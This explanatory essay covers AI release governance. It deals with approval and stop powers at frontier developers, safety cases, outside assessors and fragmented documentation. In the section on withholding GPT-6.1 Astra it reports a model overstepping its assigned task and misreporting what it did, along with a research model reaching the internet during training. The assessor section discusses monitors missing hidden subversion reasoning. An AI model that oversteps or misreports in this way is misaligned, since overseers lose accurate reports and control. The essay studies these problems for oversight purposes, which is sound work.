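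Letting a developer own such a tool can also have advantages. Promptfoo expects access to OpenAI's research to help it catch vulnerabilities earlier. It has promised to keep its test suite open source and to keep supporting models from many providers. Outsiders can read open-source code and maintain their own copy if they dislike the changes. But the promise applies to the open-source suite, and OpenAI also plans to build the technology into Frontier, its commercial platform for AI agents.

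Customers can check whether a tool owner's incentive to favour its own models has biased the results. They can write their own test cases, use a judge model from another developer, and repeat a sample of the tests in a second tool. If the two tools give most models similar scores but the owner's tool scores the owner's models higher than the second tool does, the customer should read the transcripts before choosing a model.

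### One platform or several

The strongest argument for a single platform is that it has fewer connections to break. A shared database can give a version the same identifier in its test results, approval and traces, with no scripts to maintain. Few projects in Zampetti and colleagues' study combined even two frameworks, and a team that would never connect four separate tools is better off with one platform that works.

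A single platform may also cause fewer delays. Suppose a release needs four separate services, each available 99.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, all four are available 98% of the time, so at least one is down for about 14 hours a month, compared with less than four hours for a single service. But when a single platform fails, staff may lose the release gate, the monitor and the rollback control together, so the organisation should be able to withdraw a version without the platform.

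Using a single platform also concentrates power. If the same administrator account can edit a prompt, change its tests and delete log entries, the records are not reliable evidence of what that administrator did. Separating these permissions and having an outside witness for the log reduce this risk.

For a small company with one or two AI systems, a single platform is probably the better choice if it can export the company's records in a format that other software can read. A large company whose teams already use different tools has more reason to add a governance layer, because moving every team to one suite could take years. Either company should keep its own copies of its prompts, test cases, transcripts and approvals, each filed under the content hash. It can check these copies once or twice a year by reconstructing the approval of an old release without logging in to the platform.

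## Who may release or stop a model at the frontier AI developers

An approval record names the person who agreed to a release. To judge how meaningful the approval is, an outsider also needs to know whether that person could have refused and whether anyone else could have stopped the release. These questions matter most at the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because their models can reach many millions of users and some can do damage even during training.

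A release process gives people three separate powers, which are to recommend, to approve and to stop. Those who recommend examine the evidence and give advice, and those who approve decide whether a version goes ahead. Those who can stop may halt a release, a training run or a live system without first asking whoever approved it. At the insurer, the lead tester recommends and the head of home claims approves. The insurer could also let any claims handler on duty switch off payments, because a faulty assistant could go on paying the wrong people all night if handlers had to phone the head of home claims first.

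It makes sense to let more people stop a model than approve one. A needless stop wastes some hours of work, but staff can reverse it, whereas they can't reverse a payment to a stranger or the publication of a model's weights.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them, and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared three such policies in an early version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment when the developer's safeguards could not manage the risk. The developers said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

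OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

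Under the *Preparedness Framework*, if a model's abilities reach the "High" threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If they reach "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

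A company may still release a model that reaches the highest threshold, but it must add safeguards, and somebody must then judge whether they are good enough.

### Who holds each power

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the board committee can also halt a release, and that its oversight was a key part of OpenAI's agreements with regulators in California and Delaware.

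The division of powers comes from the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The process OpenAI described in November still relies on the same advisory group and board committee.

OpenAI's May framework also requires a written reason for each approval. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the written reason includes foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being valid, so staff know what to watch for after release. An insurer could similarly write that its approval assumes fewer than 3,000 claims a month, and review the approval after a storm.

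Under this arrangement, the risk specialists can only advise, while the executives who approve a release are also responsible for the company's revenue. The board committee is the main check on those executives, but it can stop a release only if it hears about a problem in time.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, had the power to approve model releases. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

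The same comparison describes a Google DeepMind rule that applies once a model reaches an "alert threshold". The company then prepares a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The rule gives three examples, joined by "and/or": Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. This wording lets the company choose the council that best fits the case, but an employee who thinks a plan is inadequate can't tell from the rule which council to persuade.

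The Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrangements date from 2025, and developers revise such policies often. The arrangements deal mostly with approval. A condition for halting a model is of little use outside working hours unless someone on duty has the authority to decide that the model has met it.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how a model moves from training to the public. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after a security incident in July. The fullest press account of the new process is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A model must pass a safety review of both itself and its safeguards before it enters the next stage.

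| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees use it for their ordinary work | The model's own behaviour, misuse filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations use it | The model's own behaviour, misuse filters and later investigation of suspicious use |

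OpenAI assumes that a model in the research stage may not yet behave as its developers intend. The company says that alignment, the work of getting a model to do so, is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm by itself. It therefore trains frontier models without internet access.

Giving staff access to a model greatly increases risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. Before this step, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction, and replays records of work done with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave on realistic tasks. Staff get the same filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public will get. Employees who use Codex must normally also use a program that examines risky-looking actions and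 refers them back to the user.

An assistant can delete files or send confidential documents to the wrong address as soon as employees start using it. An insurer that tries out a new assistant with its own claims handlers should therefore require approval before the trial as well as before the public release. Many ordinary companies would treat such a trial as informal and hold their first real review only before the public release.

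Before a public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, tests the safeguards with automated attacks, and publishes the results in a system card, a document that describes the system and its tests. Outsiders also test its most capable models. Internal use works like a canary release with employees as the first users, and staff review the alerts from it before the public release to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

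Since the review covers the model and its safeguards together, the approval should identify both, as the insurer's registry entry does. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, which is weaker than a requirement to check every one. The group has real authority in one area, the publication of safety incidents. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish one, and the group decides if staff disagree.

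### Stopping a run that has already started

Reviews take place before a stage begins, so OpenAI needs another way to handle problems that arise during one. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central record of research jobs in progress and a way to stop them within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The 35 seconds exclude the time people take to decide. On 20 September 2026, a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine it three minutes later, but the job did not stop until two and a half hours had passed. A 35-second switch would have helped little if staff spent most of that time deciding whether to use it.

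An organisation can shorten this delay by agreeing in advance on what should trigger a stop, as the insurer did before its canary release. OpenAI has done so for one case. If monitoring detects that a model in the research stage has reached the internet, the system calls security staff and stops the job automatically. Less obvious problems still need a person's judgement, and the person on duty needs to know that a mistaken stop will not count against them.

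OpenAI has also stopped much larger pieces of work. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest model planned for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. After the September event, it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. These pauses show that the company's leaders are willing to interrupt expensive work. But the leaders chose each pause themselves, so the pauses are weaker evidence about what would happen if the advisory group wanted to stop a project and the leaders did not.

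### Safety cases and lists of passed thresholds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that the argument should be defensible and apply to a given context. For example, a case for using the claims assistant on burst pipes would not cover medical claims. Other industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power, have long used safety cases.

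Version 22 of the claims assistant illustrates how a safety case differs from a list of passed thresholds. Before its canary release, the list would have contained three passes: payments were about as accurate as before, enough answers mentioned exclusions, and no payment exceeded 500 euros. A safety case would start from a claim, for example that the assistant is safe enough to handle a tenth of all home claims for two weeks. It would then give the reasons:

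| Reason | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No payment can exceed 500 euros | The payment tool blocked every larger request in the tests | Nobody has changed the limit since |
| Wrong payments are rare | Results on 500 invented claims | Real customers behave like the invented ones |
| Staff can correct wrong payments quickly | Handlers will check payments during the canary | Enough handlers are available |

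The assumption in the second row was false, because real customers corrected their figures, unlike the invented ones. The list has no place to record this assumption, but a claims handler could have read it in the safety case and objected.

A safety case can leave out an assumption that turns out to matter. The people who write it usually want the release to go ahead, and a long, well-written argument is harder to reject than a score of 71% against a threshold of 90%. Safety cases and thresholds therefore work best together, because the safety case justifies the choice of tests and thresholds, and the thresholds prevent its writers from explaining away a bad result.

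In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI gives more weight to training than a traditional release gate does, because results from a finished model come too late to prevent anything that happens during the run.

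OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability. In September, it was still working on a framework to turn the early guidelines into fixed practice, and outsiders could not yet use safety cases to check whether a particular run should have gone ahead.

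OpenAI's existing thresholds involve judgement. Under its May framework, it treats a single measurement of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower bound, since better tools or prompts may later bring out more. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. This is sensible when the tests are uncertain, but two honest reviewers could reach different decisions from the same scores, so the written reasons for a decision matter as much as the scores.

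### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published those guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported this earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

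The model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without checking with the user, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Jain told the Journal the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

The two faults make each other worse. If an assistant exceeds its instructions but reports this honestly, the user can object and limit the damage, but if it also misreports its work, the user may not find out until much later. The insurer would face this problem if an assistant paid a claim without permission and then told the handler that the claim was still waiting for approval. The handler could discover this only by checking the payment record.

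OpenAI could have issued the equivalent of a waiver, but it held the model back to its own disadvantage. The model was meant for both ChatGPT and Codex, and the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's users therefore waited about a month longer than planned. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

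This is good evidence that a safety result can stop a commercially important release at OpenAI, but it shows less about how the release gate works. According to Kanchwala, the Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how far the model missed the standard, or whether a fixed rule blocked it or executives weighed the evidence and decided to wait. Outsiders also can't use this case to estimate how often OpenAI releases a model with similar results. They would need a list of every release candidate, every failed condition and every exception.

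### Resignation and dismissals at OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, does not think the company's gates are reliable. He resigned and, in an essay about the decision, called the company's culture "broken" (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

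The pauses in August and September and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra support OpenAI's reply, but they do not settle the dispute over its culture. A gate is easiest to apply when a failure is clear. Culture matters more when the evidence is ambiguous and a tester has to decide whether to raise a doubt that may delay everyone else's work. Robinson was well placed to see how the company turned test results into public reports, though this is still one person's account.

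OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company announced on 9 October that an investigation had found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust". The three dispute the allegations and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

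Both accounts could be partly true. A company that stores dangerous information has to enforce rules about who may share it, and an employee can break such a rule while trying to make a model safer. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have treated the same conduct differently in another department.

The dismissals may affect the release process whatever the reason for them. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the way people had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend a delay only if it knows about a problem, and it often depends on employees to report it. OpenAI's rules let anyone propose an incident for publication, but an employee who fears losing their job over a disagreement may not do so. The company could measure this effect by counting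 the objections staff raise before each release. A sudden fall in that number after October would be a warning sign, even if every release went well.

### Outside assessors and their access

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier developers promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. These evaluators could see evidence that a company might leave out of its own reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this promise on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar one.

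OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.
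- Transluce will spend six weeks on site to find out how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which analyses the calculations inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings.

Apollo's assessment resembles a check of a safety case. It will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' controls: training did not reward it, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during staff use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model could plan subversion without revealing it in its written reasoning, finding no attempts would be weak evidence that it had made none.

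*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the conditions on what it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means.

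Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show this, Apollo can report it. If they don't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but the public will not learn about the monitor. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it also lets the company decide whether evidence that exists only in its employees' memories becomes public.

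Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these conditions an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used this right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The narrower pilot could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

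Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says each assessor gets the internal resources its evaluation needs, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. It calls this a first phase, and says it is meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that last point plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise.

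OpenAI has legitimate reasons to limit access, since its weights and training methods would be valuable to competitors and dangerous if misused. But access according to need, unlike employee-level access, requires someone to decide in advance what the evaluation needs, and an assessor looking for unknown problems can't always say which records will reveal them. METR's agreement handles this better than most because METR can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more, though only within the one training run the two sides chose.

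The assessors' independence is a further concern. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He describes Goodfire's part of the pilot as close to contract work. OpenAI's rules for the assessments include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

The assessors can examine and publish, but the announced plans give them no vote on a release and no power to stop a run. Apollo Research warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions. OpenAI could increase that influence by requiring the Safety Advisory Group to answer each serious finding in writing before a model moves to its next stage. If leadership then went ahead against an assessor's advice, the board committee would have both arguments while it could still stop the release.

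## Fragmented documentation: what it is and whether it weakens safety

A board committee, an outside assessor and the insurer's head of home claims all judge an AI system mainly from records written by other people. Critics of current practice say these records are too scattered, and that this leads to unsafe releases.

Documentation is fragmented when the records about one system are kept in several places with no shared identifier to link them. Suppose the insurer keeps the claims assistant's prompt in its code repository as "revision 31", the test results in a spreadsheet called "spring tests", and the risk assessment in a text file about "the claims chatbot". Each record may be accurate, but nobody can tell from them whether the spring tests used revision 31, or whether the risk assessment covers an assistant that can make payments.

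Missing documentation is a different fault from fragmented documentation. If nobody tested the assistant on claims with exclusions, linking the existing records will not supply the missing test result. Writing several documents for different readers does not in itself make documentation fragmented either. The insurer might give its board a one-page summary, its engineers a full test report and its auditors a risk assessment. If all three name version 14, a reader can use any one to find the others.

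### What model cards and system cards contain

Most research on AI documentation concerns model cards, which describe a model rather than a whole AI system. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019, with nine sections that include intended use, training data, results for different groups of people, and ethical considerations.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the first large count of model cards, found that developers had adopted them unevenly. In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face (43%) had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

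A program searched those cards for keywords. For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2022), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues instead read 132 model documents from companies, Hugging Face and GitHub by hand, and asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each. For 18 of the questions, fewer than half of the documents contained an answer. Only 32% described uses to avoid. A vague sentence counted as much as a thorough one, so the documentation was probably worse than these figures suggest.

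Newer cards are still hard to compare. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in documentation for five leading models and 100 models on Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and how deeply its card covers governance.

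*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of what AI developers disclose, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score in this annual index was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

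The fall from 58 to 41 is not a like-for-like comparison because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that it also made several indicators harder to meet. Some companies did become less open, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

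Scores also depend heavily on what the scorer looks for. xAI came joint last in the index but was among the highest-scoring developers in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, with about 80%. The index gives a third of its points to the data, labour and computing power behind a model. In the Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the points to critical risks and safety tests, and had three language models judge how complete the public information was. A company that publishes a lot about its safety tests but very little about its training data can therefore score better in the Atlas than in the index.

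These studies all measure what developers leave out of public documents or label inconsistently. They do not show whether a company's own records about one system are consistent with each other, which the argument about fragmentation depends on. According to that argument, the facts needed for a decision are spread across different teams and tools, the records stop matching as the system changes, and decision-makers who rely on summaries may approve a system that differs from the one described.

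### Facts spread across teams and tools

The insurer's model provider knows when the hosted model changes, a manager edits the prompt, and the database team maintains the lookup tool. Testers have the transcripts, and claims handlers hear the complaints.

Research suggests fragmented documentation is common, though few researchers have looked inside companies. Bhat and colleagues cite interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, in which documentation emerged as one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying machine-learning systems. In their own sample, 45 of 132 documents referred readers to an academic paper without summarising its key points. Mamirov and colleagues argue that engineers, safety staff and communications staff work separately, so information stays in internal wikis and isolated reports. They offer this as an explanation for gaps in public documents but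 did not measure it.

Some of the facts may not exist in any record. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) found that developers of 85 open-source projects rarely logged fairness measures and privacy settings. They had chosen projects that showed signs of attention to such issues. They collected 2,937 logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log, and two researchers classified a sample of 340.

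| What the statement records | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, for example a debugging message | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

None of these categories covers fairness, privacy or explainability, although the projects' code called specialised libraries for them more than 5,700 times. Projects that pay less attention to these issues probably log even less. But developers may save such results in a notebook or report instead of a log, and public code does not show what a company records when it runs the system. The accompanying survey drew only 22 responses, a rate of 0.8%. One practitioner, when asked whether logging supported responsible AI, answered, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing."

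The study therefore supports the complaint that records are missing more than the complaint that they are scattered. Spreading facts across teams can also be sensible. The database team understands its lookup tool better than anyone else, and copying its notes into a central file creates a second version that can go out of date. The head of home claims needs only a reliable way to find each team's record for the version under review, wherever it is kept.

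### Records that drift apart

Nirujan and colleagues use the term "code–document drift" for documents that no longer describe the deployed system accurately. The risk is greatest when staff write documents by hand after development and the data, code and settings then change. Suppose ten changes in a year each require an update to an insurer's risk assessment, and staff remember each one 90% of the time. The chance that they remember all ten is about 35% (0.9^10).

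AI coding agents change software quickly, which makes them a useful test of whether documentation keeps up. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 code changes that agents proposed to public projects between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without updating any documentation file. The share was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does.

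The gaps also tended to last. When an agent changed a file without updating documentation, a later change to that file came with a documentation update within 90 days in only 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the first change had come with one. The difference remained when De Michele and Tantithamthavorn compared files within the same project, but the estimate was imprecise, at 19 percentage points plus or minus about 16.

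Many of these changes needed no new documentation, so 63.2% is not the share of documents that were wrong. The count also leaves out comments inside the code and documents stored elsewhere, and it includes no comparison with human programmers. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) comes closer to measuring real omissions. A language model flagged changes that seemed to require an update to a project's introductory document (its README). Some flags appeared to be false alarms because developers had not made the update. In one group of these apparent false alarms, 21.5% were necessary updates that the developers had overlooked.

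Documentation can also get shorter when developers build one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. A short card may be adequate if it links to the parent's card, explains what changed and gives the derived model's own test results.

Drift is the best-supported part of the argument, even though these studies cover public code and model cards rather than companies' safety files. Its effect depends on which fact goes out of date. An old payment limit in the risk assessment could mislead whoever approves the next release, which is more serious than the nuisance of an old contact name.

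### Decisions based on summaries

The head of home claims has to rely on summaries, because reading all 600 transcripts of a test run, at three minutes each, would take 30 hours.

There is some evidence that summaries influence choices. Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose moderately over the next three weeks. That suggests people read the cards, or at least that models with cards are easier to find. Choosing a model to download is very different from approving a release, and none of these studies observed managers deciding whether to approve one.

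A summary can also improve a decision, because a clear page listing the main failures is more useful to a busy manager than a folder of 600 transcripts. But Liang and colleagues found that evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, which can hide poor results for a particular group. At the insurer, an average of 93% could hide that the assistant gets most flood claims wrong. A good summary therefore breaks down the score, names the version and links to the transcripts, so that the manager can check anything that looks odd.

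### Approving a system other than the one described

A mistaken approval requires two failures. The record has to describe a different system, and nobody may notice in time.

Bhat and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears on the second. They gave 16 data scientists a notebook containing a model's code, along with a model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. Participants had about 40 minutes to complete two tasks and could correct anything they found. The eight who used ordinary tools fixed only 10 of their combined 24 errors. They were busy with other work, as approvers usually are, but nobody had warned them to look for contradictions.

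In the Grok incident of July 2025, the published prompt did not match the system in use, so anyone who judged Grok by that prompt was judging a different system. But there is no sign in xAI's account that an approver relied on the wrong document.

Companies that buy AI systems have a more ordinary version of this problem. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that most system cards focus on the underlying model and omit the system's other components and its controls, such as access checks, logging and request limits. A provider can fairly reply that it cannot describe parts its customers add. The insurer therefore needs its own description of the payment tool, however good the provider's card is.

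A release gate that compares content hashes removes much of the danger of fragmented documentation. But matching hashes don't show that a document describes the system accurately. For example, a risk assessment filed under version 22 may still describe an assistant that only answers questions, even if that version can do more.

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn offer some indirect evidence on whether poor documentation leads to faults. Of the files that agents changed without documentation, 15.3% received a bug fix within 30 days, compared with 14.1% of those changed with documentation. The gap is small, and the researchers could not tell whether missing documentation caused the faults or was just more common in hurried work. When they compared whole changes instead of single files, the documented changes had more later fixes because they were much larger.

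The argument is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown how often fragmentation leads to a mistaken approval. Its effect on investigations is easier to see. Leest and colleagues, for example, heard about a two-week search for a configuration change. An organisation could test the effect on approvals by planting a mismatch in release files and comparing how many reviewers notice it with and without linked records.

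### How laws add documents

New laws require developers to write more documents, often about the same system:

| Rules | Main documents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical file, automatic logs, written quality management system, post-market monitoring plan | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Model documentation form; for the most capable models, also a safety framework and a report on each model | Underlying duties since August 2025 |
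| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Law from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

Under the AI Act, the technical file describes a system's design, data and tests, and the provider has to keep it up to date. The logs record events while the system runs. The quality management system sets out the provider's procedures, and the post-market monitoring plan explains how the provider will collect evidence after release. The Act makes that plan part of the technical file, which helps keep the two together.

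High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. The earlier date applies to the listed purposes and the later one to products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the amendment that postponed both dates. The list covers pricing in life and health insurance but not home damage claims, so the claims assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

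The American laws in the table apply to developers of frontier models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

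The different deadlines could produce conflicting records. A developer that reports an incident to New York after three days may know much more when it reports to California after fifteen. It can report honestly both times and still give different causes. If the reports share an incident number and a date, a reader can see that the second updates the first.

ISO/IEC 42001 adds another set of records. This international standard describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the management system, so it is not evidence that anyone tested version 14 of the claims assistant.

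Standard templates may help readers compare models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) compares Hugging Face cards with a template from a proposed standard of September 2025. But two documents can follow the same template and still describe different versions of a model.

A company can meet its legal duties without fragmenting its documentation. Regulators, customers and auditors need different information, but the company can give each a separate document based on the same facts. Fragmentation starts when the legal, safety and engineering teams each collect those facts separately.

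### OpenAI's parallel frameworks

OpenAI's two frameworks on severe risks overlap. According to OpenAI (2026), the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

The *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework* do not always use the same terms. OpenAI states that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. It sorts dangerous abilities into numbered tiers, while the *Preparedness Framework* uses "High" and "Critical". For cyberattacks, Tier 3 describes much the same ability as "Critical",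 but readers have to compare the definitions to see this.

OpenAI records the results for each covered model in what the EU calls a Safety and Security Model Report. The same document serves as the transparency report for California, which avoids some duplication. OpenAI also publishes details in system cards or other reports when it launches a model. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in California, and another, based in Ireland, is responsible for compliance in the EU.

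OpenAI updates the Model Report for a model under the EU rules if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has materially weakened, for example because further training has changed the model's abilities. At least every six months, it decides whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. It may skip an update if, for instance, the model's abilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

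The framework has no similar rule for system cards. If further training made a model better at cyberattacks, OpenAI could update the Model Report while the system card still showed the results from launch. A customer who read only the card would underestimate the risk. A dated notice on the card, with a link to the latest report, would prevent this.

Keeping two frameworks lets OpenAI tighten its own policy without rewriting a legal document, and lets regulators see which commitments address which law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the two relate, and OpenAI promises to publish a record of any material change within 30 days. By the definition used here, these are mostly documents for different readers. They are also fragmented if OpenAI's staff cannot match each report to the exact model and safeguards it describes, but the public documents do not show whether staff can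 do this.

### Generating documents from the registry

A company can avoid much of the copying by generating its documents from the registry. When the insurer's pipeline builds version 23, it can automatically fill in the version number, hosted model, tools, payment limit and test results. The same data can go into a summary for the board, a report for engineers and a file for regulators, so a change to the payment limit appears in all three.

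Automation can fill in sections that people neglect. In Liang and colleagues' data, only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools had apparently generated 542 of these from a standard template. The README study suggests that a language model can also alert staff to updates they have missed.

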